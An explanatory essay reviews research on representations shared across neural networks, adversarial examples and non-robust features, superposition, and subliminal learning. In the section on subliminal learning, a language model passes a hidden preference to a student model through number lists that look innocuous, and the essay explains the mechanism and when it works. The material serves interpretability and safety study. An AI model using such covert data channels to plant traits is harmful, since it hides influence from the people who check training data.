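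Semantic dimensions dominated the human set. VGG-16 had many more dimensions that were visual, such as "round" or "green", or that mixed visual and semantic information, and four other networks showed the same tendency. This is consistent with the later finding that the most universal dimensions are semantic, because a network can share its semantic dimensions with others and still rely heavily on visual ones. Expert raters found only about 9% of VGG-16's dimensions unclear, close to the 7% of the human dimensions. With a different method and different raters, the share of uninterpretable dimensions may therefore look much smaller than the 78% among the least universal dimensions would suggest.

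By the response test, the network's "animal" and "string" dimensions are at best partial matches for the human dimensions with those labels. The mismatch appeared only when Mahner and colleagues searched for photographs that scored high on a human dimension and low on the corresponding network one, or the reverse. The network's "animal" dimension was weak for some animals and strong for cages and wire mesh. Its "string" dimension included thin, curved things that were not string. The standard checks had seemed to confirm the labels, since heat maps highlighted sensible parts of the images and pictures generated to maximise a dimension looked like what its label described.

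### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

So networks share some dimensions and differ in many others. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, made a much stronger claim: as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on one shared statistical model of reality, even when one network has only ever processed images and another only text. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Images and captions are the shadows, and the events in the world that produced them are what the networks come to model. (The natural abstraction hypothesis, that many kinds of learner will arrive at the same concepts because the world's structure favours them, is a close relative.)

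Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect this. The more tasks a network must perform, the fewer representations work well for all of them. If a best representation exists, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it, while two small networks may learn different substitutes. Deep networks also tend to favour simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this bias to grow with size, which would narrow the range of representations that large networks learn.

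Huh and colleagues drew their main evidence from a measure called mutual nearest neighbours. They used 1,024 pictures with captions. For each picture, they found the ten others that a vision network treats as most similar, and for its caption, the ten others that a language model treats as most similar. The score is the average fraction of items that appear on both lists. If a photograph of a beagle shares three of its ten neighbours with its caption, it contributes 0.3 to the average. They found that better language models scored higher against vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a varied set of visual tasks were more similar to one another than weak ones were.

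The 162-network study found no link between universality and accuracy, but this isn't a direct refutation because the study averaged over 50 dimensions regardless of their weight and measured accuracy on a single classification task.

### How much of the convergence is real

Gröger, Wen and Brbić argued in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (February 2026) that some of the apparent convergence was an artefact of size. The problem mainly affects measures that compare whole similarity tables. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which adjusts both tables for their averages, treats each as one long list of numbers, and computes the cosine of the angle between the lists.

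Wide layers inflate CKA because unrelated points in a high-dimensional space are all about equally far apart. Two wide networks with nothing in common will therefore both produce a table in which every item is similar to itself and about equally dissimilar to everything else, so the tables match. Depth also raises the reported score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare.

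Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling which picture goes with which caption, repeating the entire search for the best pair of layers, and finding the score *τ* that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

*s*cal = max((*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), 0)

If a pair of networks scores 0.5 and *τ* is 0.4, the calibrated score is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 0.17. After this correction, the correlation between CKA and language model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85, because chance agreement on that measure depends on the number of neighbours and items, not on network width. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are close to each other.

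Agreement about neighbours may be rather coarse, because the ten nearest of 1,024 captions need not be very near. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, April 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million items. Agreement between a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, meaning that they shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred, while pairs of networks of the same type still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. With enough pictures to choose from, a vision network might reasonably match a car to another car in the same pose, while a language model might just as reasonably match its caption to one about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours, instead of a fixed number, agreement stayed stable as the collection grew. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, which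 suggests that missing information in the captions is only part of the explanation and that the two kinds of network also organise detail differently.

In September, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once. Mutual nearest neighbours is a local measure that records only which items are neighbours, while CKA is a global measure that depends on distances. Suppose one network places four items along a line at 1, 2, 4 and 8, and another places them at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, but the distances between items are very different.

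To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances, so they used the minimum spanning tree. This tree is built by repeatedly adding the shortest link between any two items not yet connected, directly or through others, until all the items are connected. Their measure is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. It rose with model size much as neighbour agreement did, and the two measures had a correlation of 0.968 across 204 pairs of networks. When You and colleagues also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, both scores fell together, and a moderately strict requirement left only about 6% of either. They conclude that networks converge on relations, both local and global, but much less on distances.

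Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) responded to all four studies in October with *From Plato to Aristotle*. They pointed out that a minimum spanning tree must contain the link from every item to its nearest neighbour. In their tests, such links made up about 88% of those that two trees shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats the local one. This seriously weakens the claim of You and colleagues, though the other links still agreed more often than chance in nearly all pairs.

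Shi and colleagues also questioned the calibration. The pair of layers with the highest chance score tends to determine the threshold *τ*, and that score can grow with model size faster than the real score does. Subtracting *τ* may then erase a real trend. In one family of language models, the correlation between CKA and size was 0.68 before calibration and −0.85 after, but the trend kept its original sign when they calibrated a single fixed layer instead. These correlations are uncertain because the family had only three model sizes, but they are enough to keep global convergence an open question.

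Shi and colleagues argue that agreement falls on large collections at least partly because matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is a far stricter test than matching ten out of 1,024. In their experiments, each tenfold increase in the number of images divided the agreement between vision and language models by about 3.7. The factor was about 1.6 for two different vision networks, and agreement between two copies of a language model trained from different random starting weights fell by almost nothing. I don't read this as a rebuttal of Koepke and colleagues, whose point was that networks with the same representation would pass the stricter test too.

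All of these studies found that vision and language models agree far more than chance about which things belong roughly together, but none found close agreement about exact distances. It is less certain whether agreement keeps growing as models improve. Koepke and colleagues found that it levels off for recent language models when improvement is measured by reasoning tests. In another family of language models, Shi and colleagues reversed the trend in neighbour agreement, from 0.84 to −0.92, just by changing how they normalised the activations.

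### Whether shared dimensions are human ones

Even complete convergence would not show that networks have human concepts. Every measure in this dispute compares one network's similarities with another's without identifying what those similarities are based on, so two networks could have identical similarity tables and both be unintelligible to people.

Universality also depends on which networks are compared. Chen and Bonner note that one could train a set of networks to count the red pixels in an image, and the count would be universal within the set but have little to do with the brain. They also examined 20 untrained networks with random weights. Some components appeared in all 20, but they mostly tracked coarse gradients of brightness and were much less brain-like than the components shared by trained networks. Trained networks can also share foreign sensitivities, since an image altered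 to fool one of them often fools others.

The sample of 162 networks also reflects human choices. As Mahner and colleagues acknowledge, researchers built the networks mostly for tasks that people find useful. People also took the photographs, usually of things they care about, and in many cases chose the labels. Some of the overlap between universal and human dimensions may come from these choices, and networks trained on data that no person selected might converge on different dimensions.

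In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) make a more general objection, drawing on Fodor. A state that occurs for dogs, and also for horses in poor light, could represent dogs and be wrong about the horses, or it could correctly represent anything that is either a dog or a horse in poor light. The tree feature that responds to a lamp post is ambiguous in the same way. Finding the same state in a second network does not show which reading is right, because the second network will respond to the same horses. Landau and Keren argue that to decide whether the state is in error, one has to look at what it does for the network and how later parts of the network use it.

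Other researchers had switched off the units for beds and trees to see whether a network got worse at recognising those things in particular, which is close to the behaviour test. The evidence on universal dimensions doesn't yet include such an experiment. The raters' labels and the brain scans concern what the dimensions respond to, and neither Mahner and colleagues nor Chen and Bonner switched off a universal "animal" dimension to see whether the network got worse at recognising animals in particular.

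## Training a classifier on patterns people cannot see

The dimensions that people could not interpret in the 162 networks may or may not have affected what those networks did, but there is direct evidence that another kind of uninterpretable pattern can affect what a network does. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that a classifier can learn to recognise frogs and trucks from patterns too faint for people to see, even when everything visible in its training photographs contradicts their labels.

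### Adversarial examples

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that a change to a photograph, usually too small to see, can make an image classifier mislabel it. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Researchers make one with much the same algorithm they use for training, but they keep the network's weights fixed and adjust the pixels in small steps that make a wrong label more likely. An adversarial example made for one network often causes errors in others, even if they have a different architecture or were trained on different photographs. This property, called transferability, is hard to explain if adversarial examples are quirks of individual networks.

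Goodfellow and colleagues soon gave the best-known example, a photograph of a panda that a network confidently classified as a gibbon after they added faint noise. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they respond almost linearly to small changes in their input, so the effects of many tiny changes add up. Suppose a unit sums 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1 or −0.1. Raising every input with a positive weight by 0.01, and lowering every input with a negative weight by the same amount, raises the sum by 3,072 × 0.1 × 0.01, or about 3. Ilyas and colleagues think this is only part of the explanation, because less linear classifiers are no more robust.

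Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they have learned patterns that really do predict the label but are easy to disturb. Researchers had mostly regarded adversarial examples as defects caused by the geometry of high-dimensional spaces or by chance patterns in the training data.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

In their framework, a feature is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Take a task with two classes, where the label *y* is 1 for frogs and −1 for trucks. A feature is useful if, for some *ρ* above zero,

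E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ *ρ*

Here E is the average over the data, so the condition means that the feature tends to be positive for frogs and negative for trucks. A feature is robust if it remains useful when an adversary may make the most damaging small change *δ* to every image. That is, for some *γ* above zero,

E[min *y* · *f*(*x* + *δ*)] ≥ *γ*

where the minimum is over all the changes the adversary may make. A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images, but the adversary can push this worst-case average below zero, so that the feature points to the wrong class.

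For example, one feature might have a usefulness of 0.7, and the allowed changes might shift its value by at most 0.1. Its worst-case average is then 0.6, and it is robust. Another might have a usefulness of 0.8 but shift by up to 1.2, which gives a worst-case average of −0.4. (This simple subtraction is exact when the feature is a weighted sum of pixels.)

Ordinary training would favour the fragile feature because it is slightly more useful, and the training objective includes no preference for features people can see, such as ears and tails. Adversarial training, however, penalises fragile features. At every step, the algorithm searches for the small change to each image that increases the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image.

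### A training set without the fragile features

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs, dogs and trucks. Each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Ilyas and colleagues limited the total length of a change to 0.5. If spread evenly, a change of that length alters each number by about 0.009, or roughly two of the 256 brightness levels on a screen.

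To remove non-robust features from the training photographs, the researchers began with a network that had undergone adversarial training and so relied mainly on robust features. They recorded the activation of its second-to-last layer for a photograph of, say, a frog. Then they adjusted the pixels of a randomly chosen photograph until the network produced nearly the same activation, and labeled the result "frog". The random photograph has no systematic connection with frogs, so the only features that still predict the label should be the ones the robust network uses. They repeated this for every photograph to produce a robust training set.

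They built a non-robust set in the same way from an ordinary network. An image labelled "frog" in this set mostly still looks like the unrelated photograph it started from. They then trained new networks on each set by the ordinary method and tested them on CIFAR-10 photographs, both unmodified and altered by an adversary.

| Training data and method | Accuracy, no adversary | Changes up to 0.25 | Changes up to 0.5 |
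|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original photographs, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Robust set, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Non-robust set, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the robust set produced a fairly robust network, so the training data must be partly responsible for the vulnerability. The result in the last row is stranger, because a network trained only on images that people would consider badly mislabelled classified 87.7% of normal photographs correctly.

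### Photographs with the wrong labels

The other construction controls more strictly what people can see. Ilyas and colleagues took each training photograph, chose a new label for it, and made an adversarial example that an ordinary network classified under that label. The change was again no longer than 0.5, so the picture looked the same. They then stored the altered picture with its new label.

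The researchers chose the new labels in two ways. For the random-label set, they drew each label at random from the ten classes. For the fixed-label set, they replaced each class with the next in the list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every cat "deer". They then trained a new network from random weights on one of these sets and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. They also repeated the experiment on a subset of ImageNet with nine groups of animals.

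| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on the ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret because the dataset's ten classes are the same size, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. In the ImageNet subset, by contrast, dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes.

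These accuracies are surprising because the test photographs were ordinary ones. A person who learned from the fixed-label set would learn to call dogs "frogs", and would then get almost every test photograph wrong. If the faint patterns were quirks of the original network, ordinary photographs would not contain them, and the new network should also have failed because it would have had only the misleading visible content to go on. Since it classified 43.7% of the photographs correctly, photographs of real frogs must contain some of the pattern that the original network associated with "frog".

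The new network relied more on the faint patterns than on the visible objects. When Ilyas and colleagues scored it against the shifted labels, so that "frog" counted as the right answer for a dog, its accuracy was only 16.2%. They also built a fixed-label set using a robust network instead of the ordinary one, so the small changes carried little useful information. The result reversed when they trained a network on this set. It scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones.

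The experiment also suggests why adversarial examples transfer. If the fragile patterns are in the photographs, networks trained on similar photographs are likely to learn many of the same ones, and a change that disturbs a shared pattern can fool all the networks that learned it. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a fixed-label set made with a sixth network, a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from this set, the more often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 fooled normally trained networks of that architecture.

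### Leaked features and genuine bugs

In August 2019, the journal *Distill* published comments on the paper and its authors' replies. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the altered images might contain faint traces of ordinary, visible features. The reply to Goh illustrated the problem with a robust feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an adversary who can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, the feature is initially uncorrelated with the label. After the adversary shifts every image towards its new label, their correlation is about 0.1, which a network could learn and then apply to ordinary cats and dogs.

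Goh measured the leak with ten features from a robust linear classifier. A model that used only these features reached 23.5% on CIFAR-10 after training on the random-label set, so part of the 63.3% probably comes from robust features. After training on the fixed-label set, it reached 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had created the fixed-label set to control for this leak. In the cat and dog example, a dog relabelled "cat" still has a value of −0.9, so the visible feature points firmly to the wrong answer. The 43.7% result is therefore better evidence than the 63.3% result, even though it is lower.

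*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples carry no useful feature. Nakkiran searched for changes that make one network choose the wrong label while ten other networks, trained from different random weights, still choose the right one. This should filter out any pattern the networks share. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-label experiment with both these examples and ordinary adversarial examples, allowing larger changes than Ilyas and colleagues had.

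| How the examples were made | Share that fool a newly trained network | Accuracy after training, correct labels | Accuracy after training, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's method | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's adversarial examples fooled the original network 99.3% of the time but almost never fooled a new one. A network trained on them learned only to associate what is visible in the images with the wrong labels.

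Nakkiran also built a task whose data contain no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel, but a deep network that had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer for almost every test image after a change of 0.01.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted all this. They had meant to claim that useful non-robust features exist and cause some of the vulnerability, and that fixing bugs would therefore not remove it. They also pointed out that the examples that failed to transfer were the ones that failed to teach a new network anything, as their account predicts. Nakkiran's result does mean that an adversarial example is not, on its own, evidence that a network has a foreign feature. Researchers also need to check whether it transfers, or whether another network can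 learn from it. (A rival explanation traces much of the vulnerability to superposition inside the network.)

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, noted a problem with the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one gives a feature that meets the definition, although it contains no fragile information about the label. Nakkiran called the definition vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that gives the same values on all the real data. Ilyas et al. agreed that the definition was too loose but argued that the experiment was stricter. If the network had relied on Goh's mixtures, the adversary would have altered only their useless part. The useful part would still have indicated "dog" in pictures labelled "frog", and a network trained on those pictures would have failed on the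 test photographs.

Goh also looked for non-robust features in a linear model that separated trucks from frogs. None of the basic directions in the data was clearly both useful and fragile. But when Goh added up many directions that were each fragile and nearly useless, the sum was useful and still fragile. If features in deep networks are similar, a person looking for one distinctive mark of a frog would not find it, because the information is spread across many slight tendencies.

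### What the faint patterns might be

These patterns can represent familiar concepts, such as the color blue, even though people can't see them. Nakkiran suggests that altering a picture of a dog so that a classifier labels it a plane may give the picture a blue tint too faint to notice, because planes usually appear against the sky.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, tested a broader version of this idea. Non-robust features might respond to artefacts unrelated to the visible animal, or to small parts of what people see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, that look meaningless when an adversary adds them to another picture. To distinguish these possibilities, Springer and colleagues trained networks on random-label and fixed-label sets, so that the networks would rely on non-robust features. They then tested the networks on images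 rebuilt from a robust network's activations, in which only robust features should predict the label. If non-robust features responded to unrelated artefacts, the rebuilt images would lack those artefacts, and the networks would do no better than guessing.

On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images, networks trained on random labels scored between 21% and 23%, compared with 10% for guessing. Goh's leakage could account for some of this. Networks trained on fixed labels, where leakage cannot help, scored between 11% and 14% on CIFAR-10 and between 22% and 24% on the ImageNet subset. Springer and colleagues concluded that robust and non-robust features are entangled, meaning that many non-robust features respond to details of the same things people see. The evidence supports some entanglement, but the CIFAR-10 margin is small, and most of what the networks had learned did not carry over to the rebuilt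 images. The test also measures only accuracy, so it is hard to say which details are involved.

If the entanglement is widespread, it weakens a conclusion Ilyas and colleagues drew about interpretability. They argued that no explanation can be both meaningful to people and faithful to a network that relies on non-robust features. An explanation that mentioned only ears and tails would indeed be unfaithful to such a network. But someone might still describe a non-robust feature as, for example, the fine texture along the edge of a frog's skin, and check the description by changing that texture.

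In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) challenged the description of non-robust features as "useful". They pointed out that Ilyas and colleagues had tested usefulness only for supervised learning, in which the network trains on labelled examples. A meaningless mark stamped on every photograph of a frog would also be useful in that setting. Li, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the robust and non-robust sets and trained networks on them in three ways that use no labels: matching different versions of the same image, filling in missing patches, and removing noise. They then trained a linear probe to predict the class from each network's activations, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy it reached when the network had trained on the original photographs.

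The lowest ratio across the four training methods was 0.791 for the robust CIFAR-10 images and 0.307 for the non-robust images, although the non-robust images had worked well for supervised learning. Adversarial examples also transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and do not capture what the images are about. They also found that the robust set gave little protection against stronger attacks or under the other training methods.

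These results don't contradict the original experiment, which showed only that the patterns predict labels. Patterns that barely alter any pixel are probably of little use for filling in missing patches, so training on that task does little to make a network represent them, whether or not they are real properties of frogs. But the results do narrow the claim about transfer. Different architectures share non-robust features when they are trained on the same task, which fits the evidence from the 162 networks that the training task affects which dimensions are common. There is no evidence so far that the faint patterns are useful for as many purposes as the human concept "frog", which helps people name, draw, catch and avoid frogs.

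### Learning from another network's mistakes

In the experiments with wrong labels, a trained network always influenced the data. Wallace (2019) argued in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that this influence was the real explanation for the results. Wallace trained a network briefly, had it label its own training photographs, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered photographs and their wrong labels still classified 49.7% of test photographs correctly. Wallace also used a network that recognised handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels then recognised 91% of real handwritten digits.

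Wallace considered both results a form of distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The reply was that the student must be acquiring the teacher's features, as Ilyas and colleagues had claimed. For example, if the teacher mistakes a horse on grass for a frog, the student can learn that green backgrounds go with frogs. Nakkiran's examples support the reply, because their labels also matched a trained network's answers, yet a new network learned nothing useful from them. Still, Wallace's experiments show that a network can learn from labels that look absurd without using a foreign feature, since anyone can see a green background.

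### Traits hidden in number sequences

Language models can also pass on information through data in which people see nothing relevant. Cloud and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning; *Nature* published their paper in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The teacher is a language model instructed to love cats. The researchers ask it to continue lists of random numbers, such as 378, 232, 489, 550, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers. They then train a student, which starts as the same model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it answers "cat" more often than before the training.

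The effect can be large. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, asked students which animal they loved, and 42% of the answers named a cat, up from 8% before training. These students could also process images. After training only on numbers, most of them represented unrelated photographs as slightly closer to photographs of the teacher's favourite thing.

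Students often pick up something cruder than the teacher's preference. When the teacher was instructed to hate cats, its students still named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers. With owls, however, students rarely named the owl as their favourite unless their teacher loved owls. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that related traits rise along with the teacher's, sometimes by more. The content is therefore familiar, roughly "cat" or "animals like cats", but nobody could read the code by looking at the numbers.

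*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains how numbers could carry such content. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activations by roughly the same amount in the same direction on every prompt. This shift makes the teacher more likely to mention cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers it picks. The easiest way for the student to imitate those numbers is to learn the same shift, which also affects its answers about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift from the teacher, its numbers passed on almost none of the preference. When they reset the student's activations along the direction it had learned, more than half of the effect disappeared.

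The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students with a standard opening instruction that identified the model as Qwen. In one setting, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but it was only 12.9% when they left out the instruction during testing. They found the effect when they trained only a small set of added weights, a common shortcut called LoRA, but not when they trained all the weights. However, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found it with full training in a small model, so the effect does not require LoRA.

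### Whether the student must start as a copy

Cloud and colleagues had found that traits did not pass between different models. They also gave a mathematical reason why sharing initial weights should matter. Under certain conditions, when a student with the teacher's initial weights takes a step towards matching any of the teacher's outputs, its weights also move towards the teacher's. Blank and colleagues add that the side effects of a shift in activations differ between models. For example, a shift along each model's direction for "cat" may make different numbers more likely.

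Tang and colleagues tested the requirement on two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo, whose starting weights and training data they could vary separately. They measured how likely each student was to name the teacher's animal and compared this with the likelihood for control students trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher. The table gives the share of students that were more likely to name the animal than every control and, among those students, the median gain in probability over the matched control.

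| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 points |
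| One Pythia and one OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

Every condition produced more successful students than expected by chance, so a shared starting model is not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to require long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

Some of the code was simple. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the teacher's lists with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher began a list with each number. These artificial lists kept between 40% and 92% of the original effect in Pythia and between 5% and 36% in OLMo. Earlier experiments with larger chat models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect.

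Preferences transferred between different models more readily when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, with transfer in 26 of 30 pairs. But those probabilities include the teacher's probabilities for animal names. When Tang and colleagues excluded those names in a test with two sizes of Pythia, preferences barely transferred from the smaller model to the larger.

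Non-robust features behave differently because the patterns are in the photographs before any network is trained on them. Networks with different architectures and random starting weights can therefore all learn them from the same task. The connection between cats and particular numbers, by contrast, comes mostly from the weights of one model, so a student that starts with other weights usually recovers little of it.

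## Adversarial examples in networks that store more features than they have dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial examples to faint patterns in photographs, but adversarial examples could also arise without them. A network might represent only familiar features, such as fur and wheels, but store them with so much overlap that slightly disturbing many of them makes it falsely detect another. The noise that makes a network classify a dog as a frog would then work because of the unfamiliar way the network stores features, and might have nothing to do with frogs.

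### How features share dimensions

In the two-unit layer, "tree" and "tall" took up both of the available directions, so a third feature would have had to go into superposition and overlap with them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to find out when this is worthwhile. Each input was a list of artificial features. A feature was 0 with probability *S*, and otherwise had a random value between 0 and 1. The network had to squeeze the list *x* into a smaller number of units *h* and then restore it:

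*h* = *Wx*, *x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is the direction for one feature. To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of *h* with that feature's direction and adds the feature's entry in *b*. ReLU then replaces any negative result with 0.

If two directions are not at right angles, activating one feature changes the reading of the other. This unwanted change is interference. For directions of length 1, and leaving out the offset and ReLU, the reading of feature *j* is

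*a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ (*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ)

where *a* is how active a feature is, *v* is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features.

When every feature was always active, the networks stored only as many features as they had units. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them in superposition, because features that are rarely active together seldom interfere. In the simplest case, a network stores two features in one unit, using positive numbers for the first and negative numbers for the second, so that 0.6 means the first and −0.6 means the second. The values cancel when both features are active. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, that happens on one input in 400, whereas a network that used the unit only for the first feature would miss the second on one input in 20.

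Without ReLU, every 0.6 for the first feature would also produce a reading of −0.6 for the second, and Elhage and colleagues found that superposition is then never worthwhile. A negative offset can remove small positive interference too, but according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), it also shrinks the values of real features.

### Three features in a plane

For three equally common and important features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle. Let "tree" have the direction (1, 0), "dog" (−0.5, 0.87) and "car" (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5, so before ReLU the tree reading is

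tree − 0.5 × dog − 0.5 × car

| Input (tree, dog, car) | Activation | Tree reading | Dog reading | Car reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.4, 0) | (−0.2, 0.35) | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0, 0) | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.3, 0) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, the network reads all three correctly. But raising "dog" and "car" by 0.2 each halves the tree reading, although the tree itself hasn't changed. If the network reports a tree only when the reading is above 0.25, it no longer reports the tree. The increases also don't show up in the dog and car readings. If each feature is independently active 5% of the time, all three are active together on one input in 8,000, so training does little to correct errors on this combination.

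The effect grows with the number of features. Suppose that 400 other features each overlap with "tree" by 0.1 or −0.1. Pushing each by 0.01, up or down so that the effects add, changes the tree reading by 400 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.4. The length of that change to the input is only 0.2, and without superposition a change of that length could shift the reading by at most 0.2. As in Goodfellow's explanation, many tiny changes add up, but superposition also explains why so many unrelated inputs have a small effect on the tree reading.

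Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks with input changes up to 10% of the length of an average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The researchers were hesitant to speculate about how much of the vulnerability of real networks is due to superposition.

### Which causes which

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and may be the main one. They tested causation in both directions in toy networks.

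To test whether superposition causes vulnerability, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks with 100 features and 20 units, and varied how often features were active, from always to 10% of the time. Networks with rarer features used more superposition and were easier to attack, apart from a dip where features formed opposite pairs. With the kind of attack Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. Making features rarer also changes the inputs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of superposition. They argue that the change in inputs should, if anything, have made the networks look more robust.

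The researchers also tested whether making networks more robust reduces superposition. They used adversarial training, with equal weight on ordinary and attacked inputs. When features were equally rare, the resulting networks stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks did. In one comparison, the average interference between features was half as large as in an ordinary network. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict, so robustness probably depends on which features overlap as well as how many do.

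In a real network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether making the network more robust reduces superposition, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition directly. They compared versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with attacks of different sizes. A sparse autoencoder reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately while using the same number of features. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and could think of no other explanation. But adversarial training might concentrate the variation in a layer's activations in fewer directions, which would make the activations easier to reconstruct however much the features overlap.

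They also counted how many of the autoencoder's features were active. In ResNet18's last stage, the average rose from 126 for ordinary images to 351 for images altered in many small steps, but only to 128 for a weaker, single-step attack. One would expect the larger rise if each disturbed feature disturbs others, although an autoencoder might need extra features to reconstruct any unusual activation.

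Stevinson and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that superposition can cause adversarial examples. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which they could calculate the correct answer after any change to the input. Each input contains evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the most evidence. When the network had as many units as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. When it had fewer, attacks did succeed, and the directions of the features predicted their form. To turn class *s* into class *t*, the best attack changes the evidence for each class *i* in proportion to

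*v*ᵢ · (*v*ₜ − *v*ₛ)

Attacks found by the usual step-by-step search had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about 0 for random changes.

The prediction was less successful in image classifiers of ordinary width. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had two units, interference between the classes predicted an attack's side effects on other classes well (a correlation of 0.89). For example, an attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". With ten units, the correlation was only 0.16. In networks without the narrow layer, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79 as a stronger penalty on large weights confined activations to fewer dimensions.

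Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers have far more than ten units in their last hidden layer, yet attacks make them misclassify images almost every time. Crowding among the ten class directions therefore can't be the main reason these attacks work, although features in earlier layers may still be crowded. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

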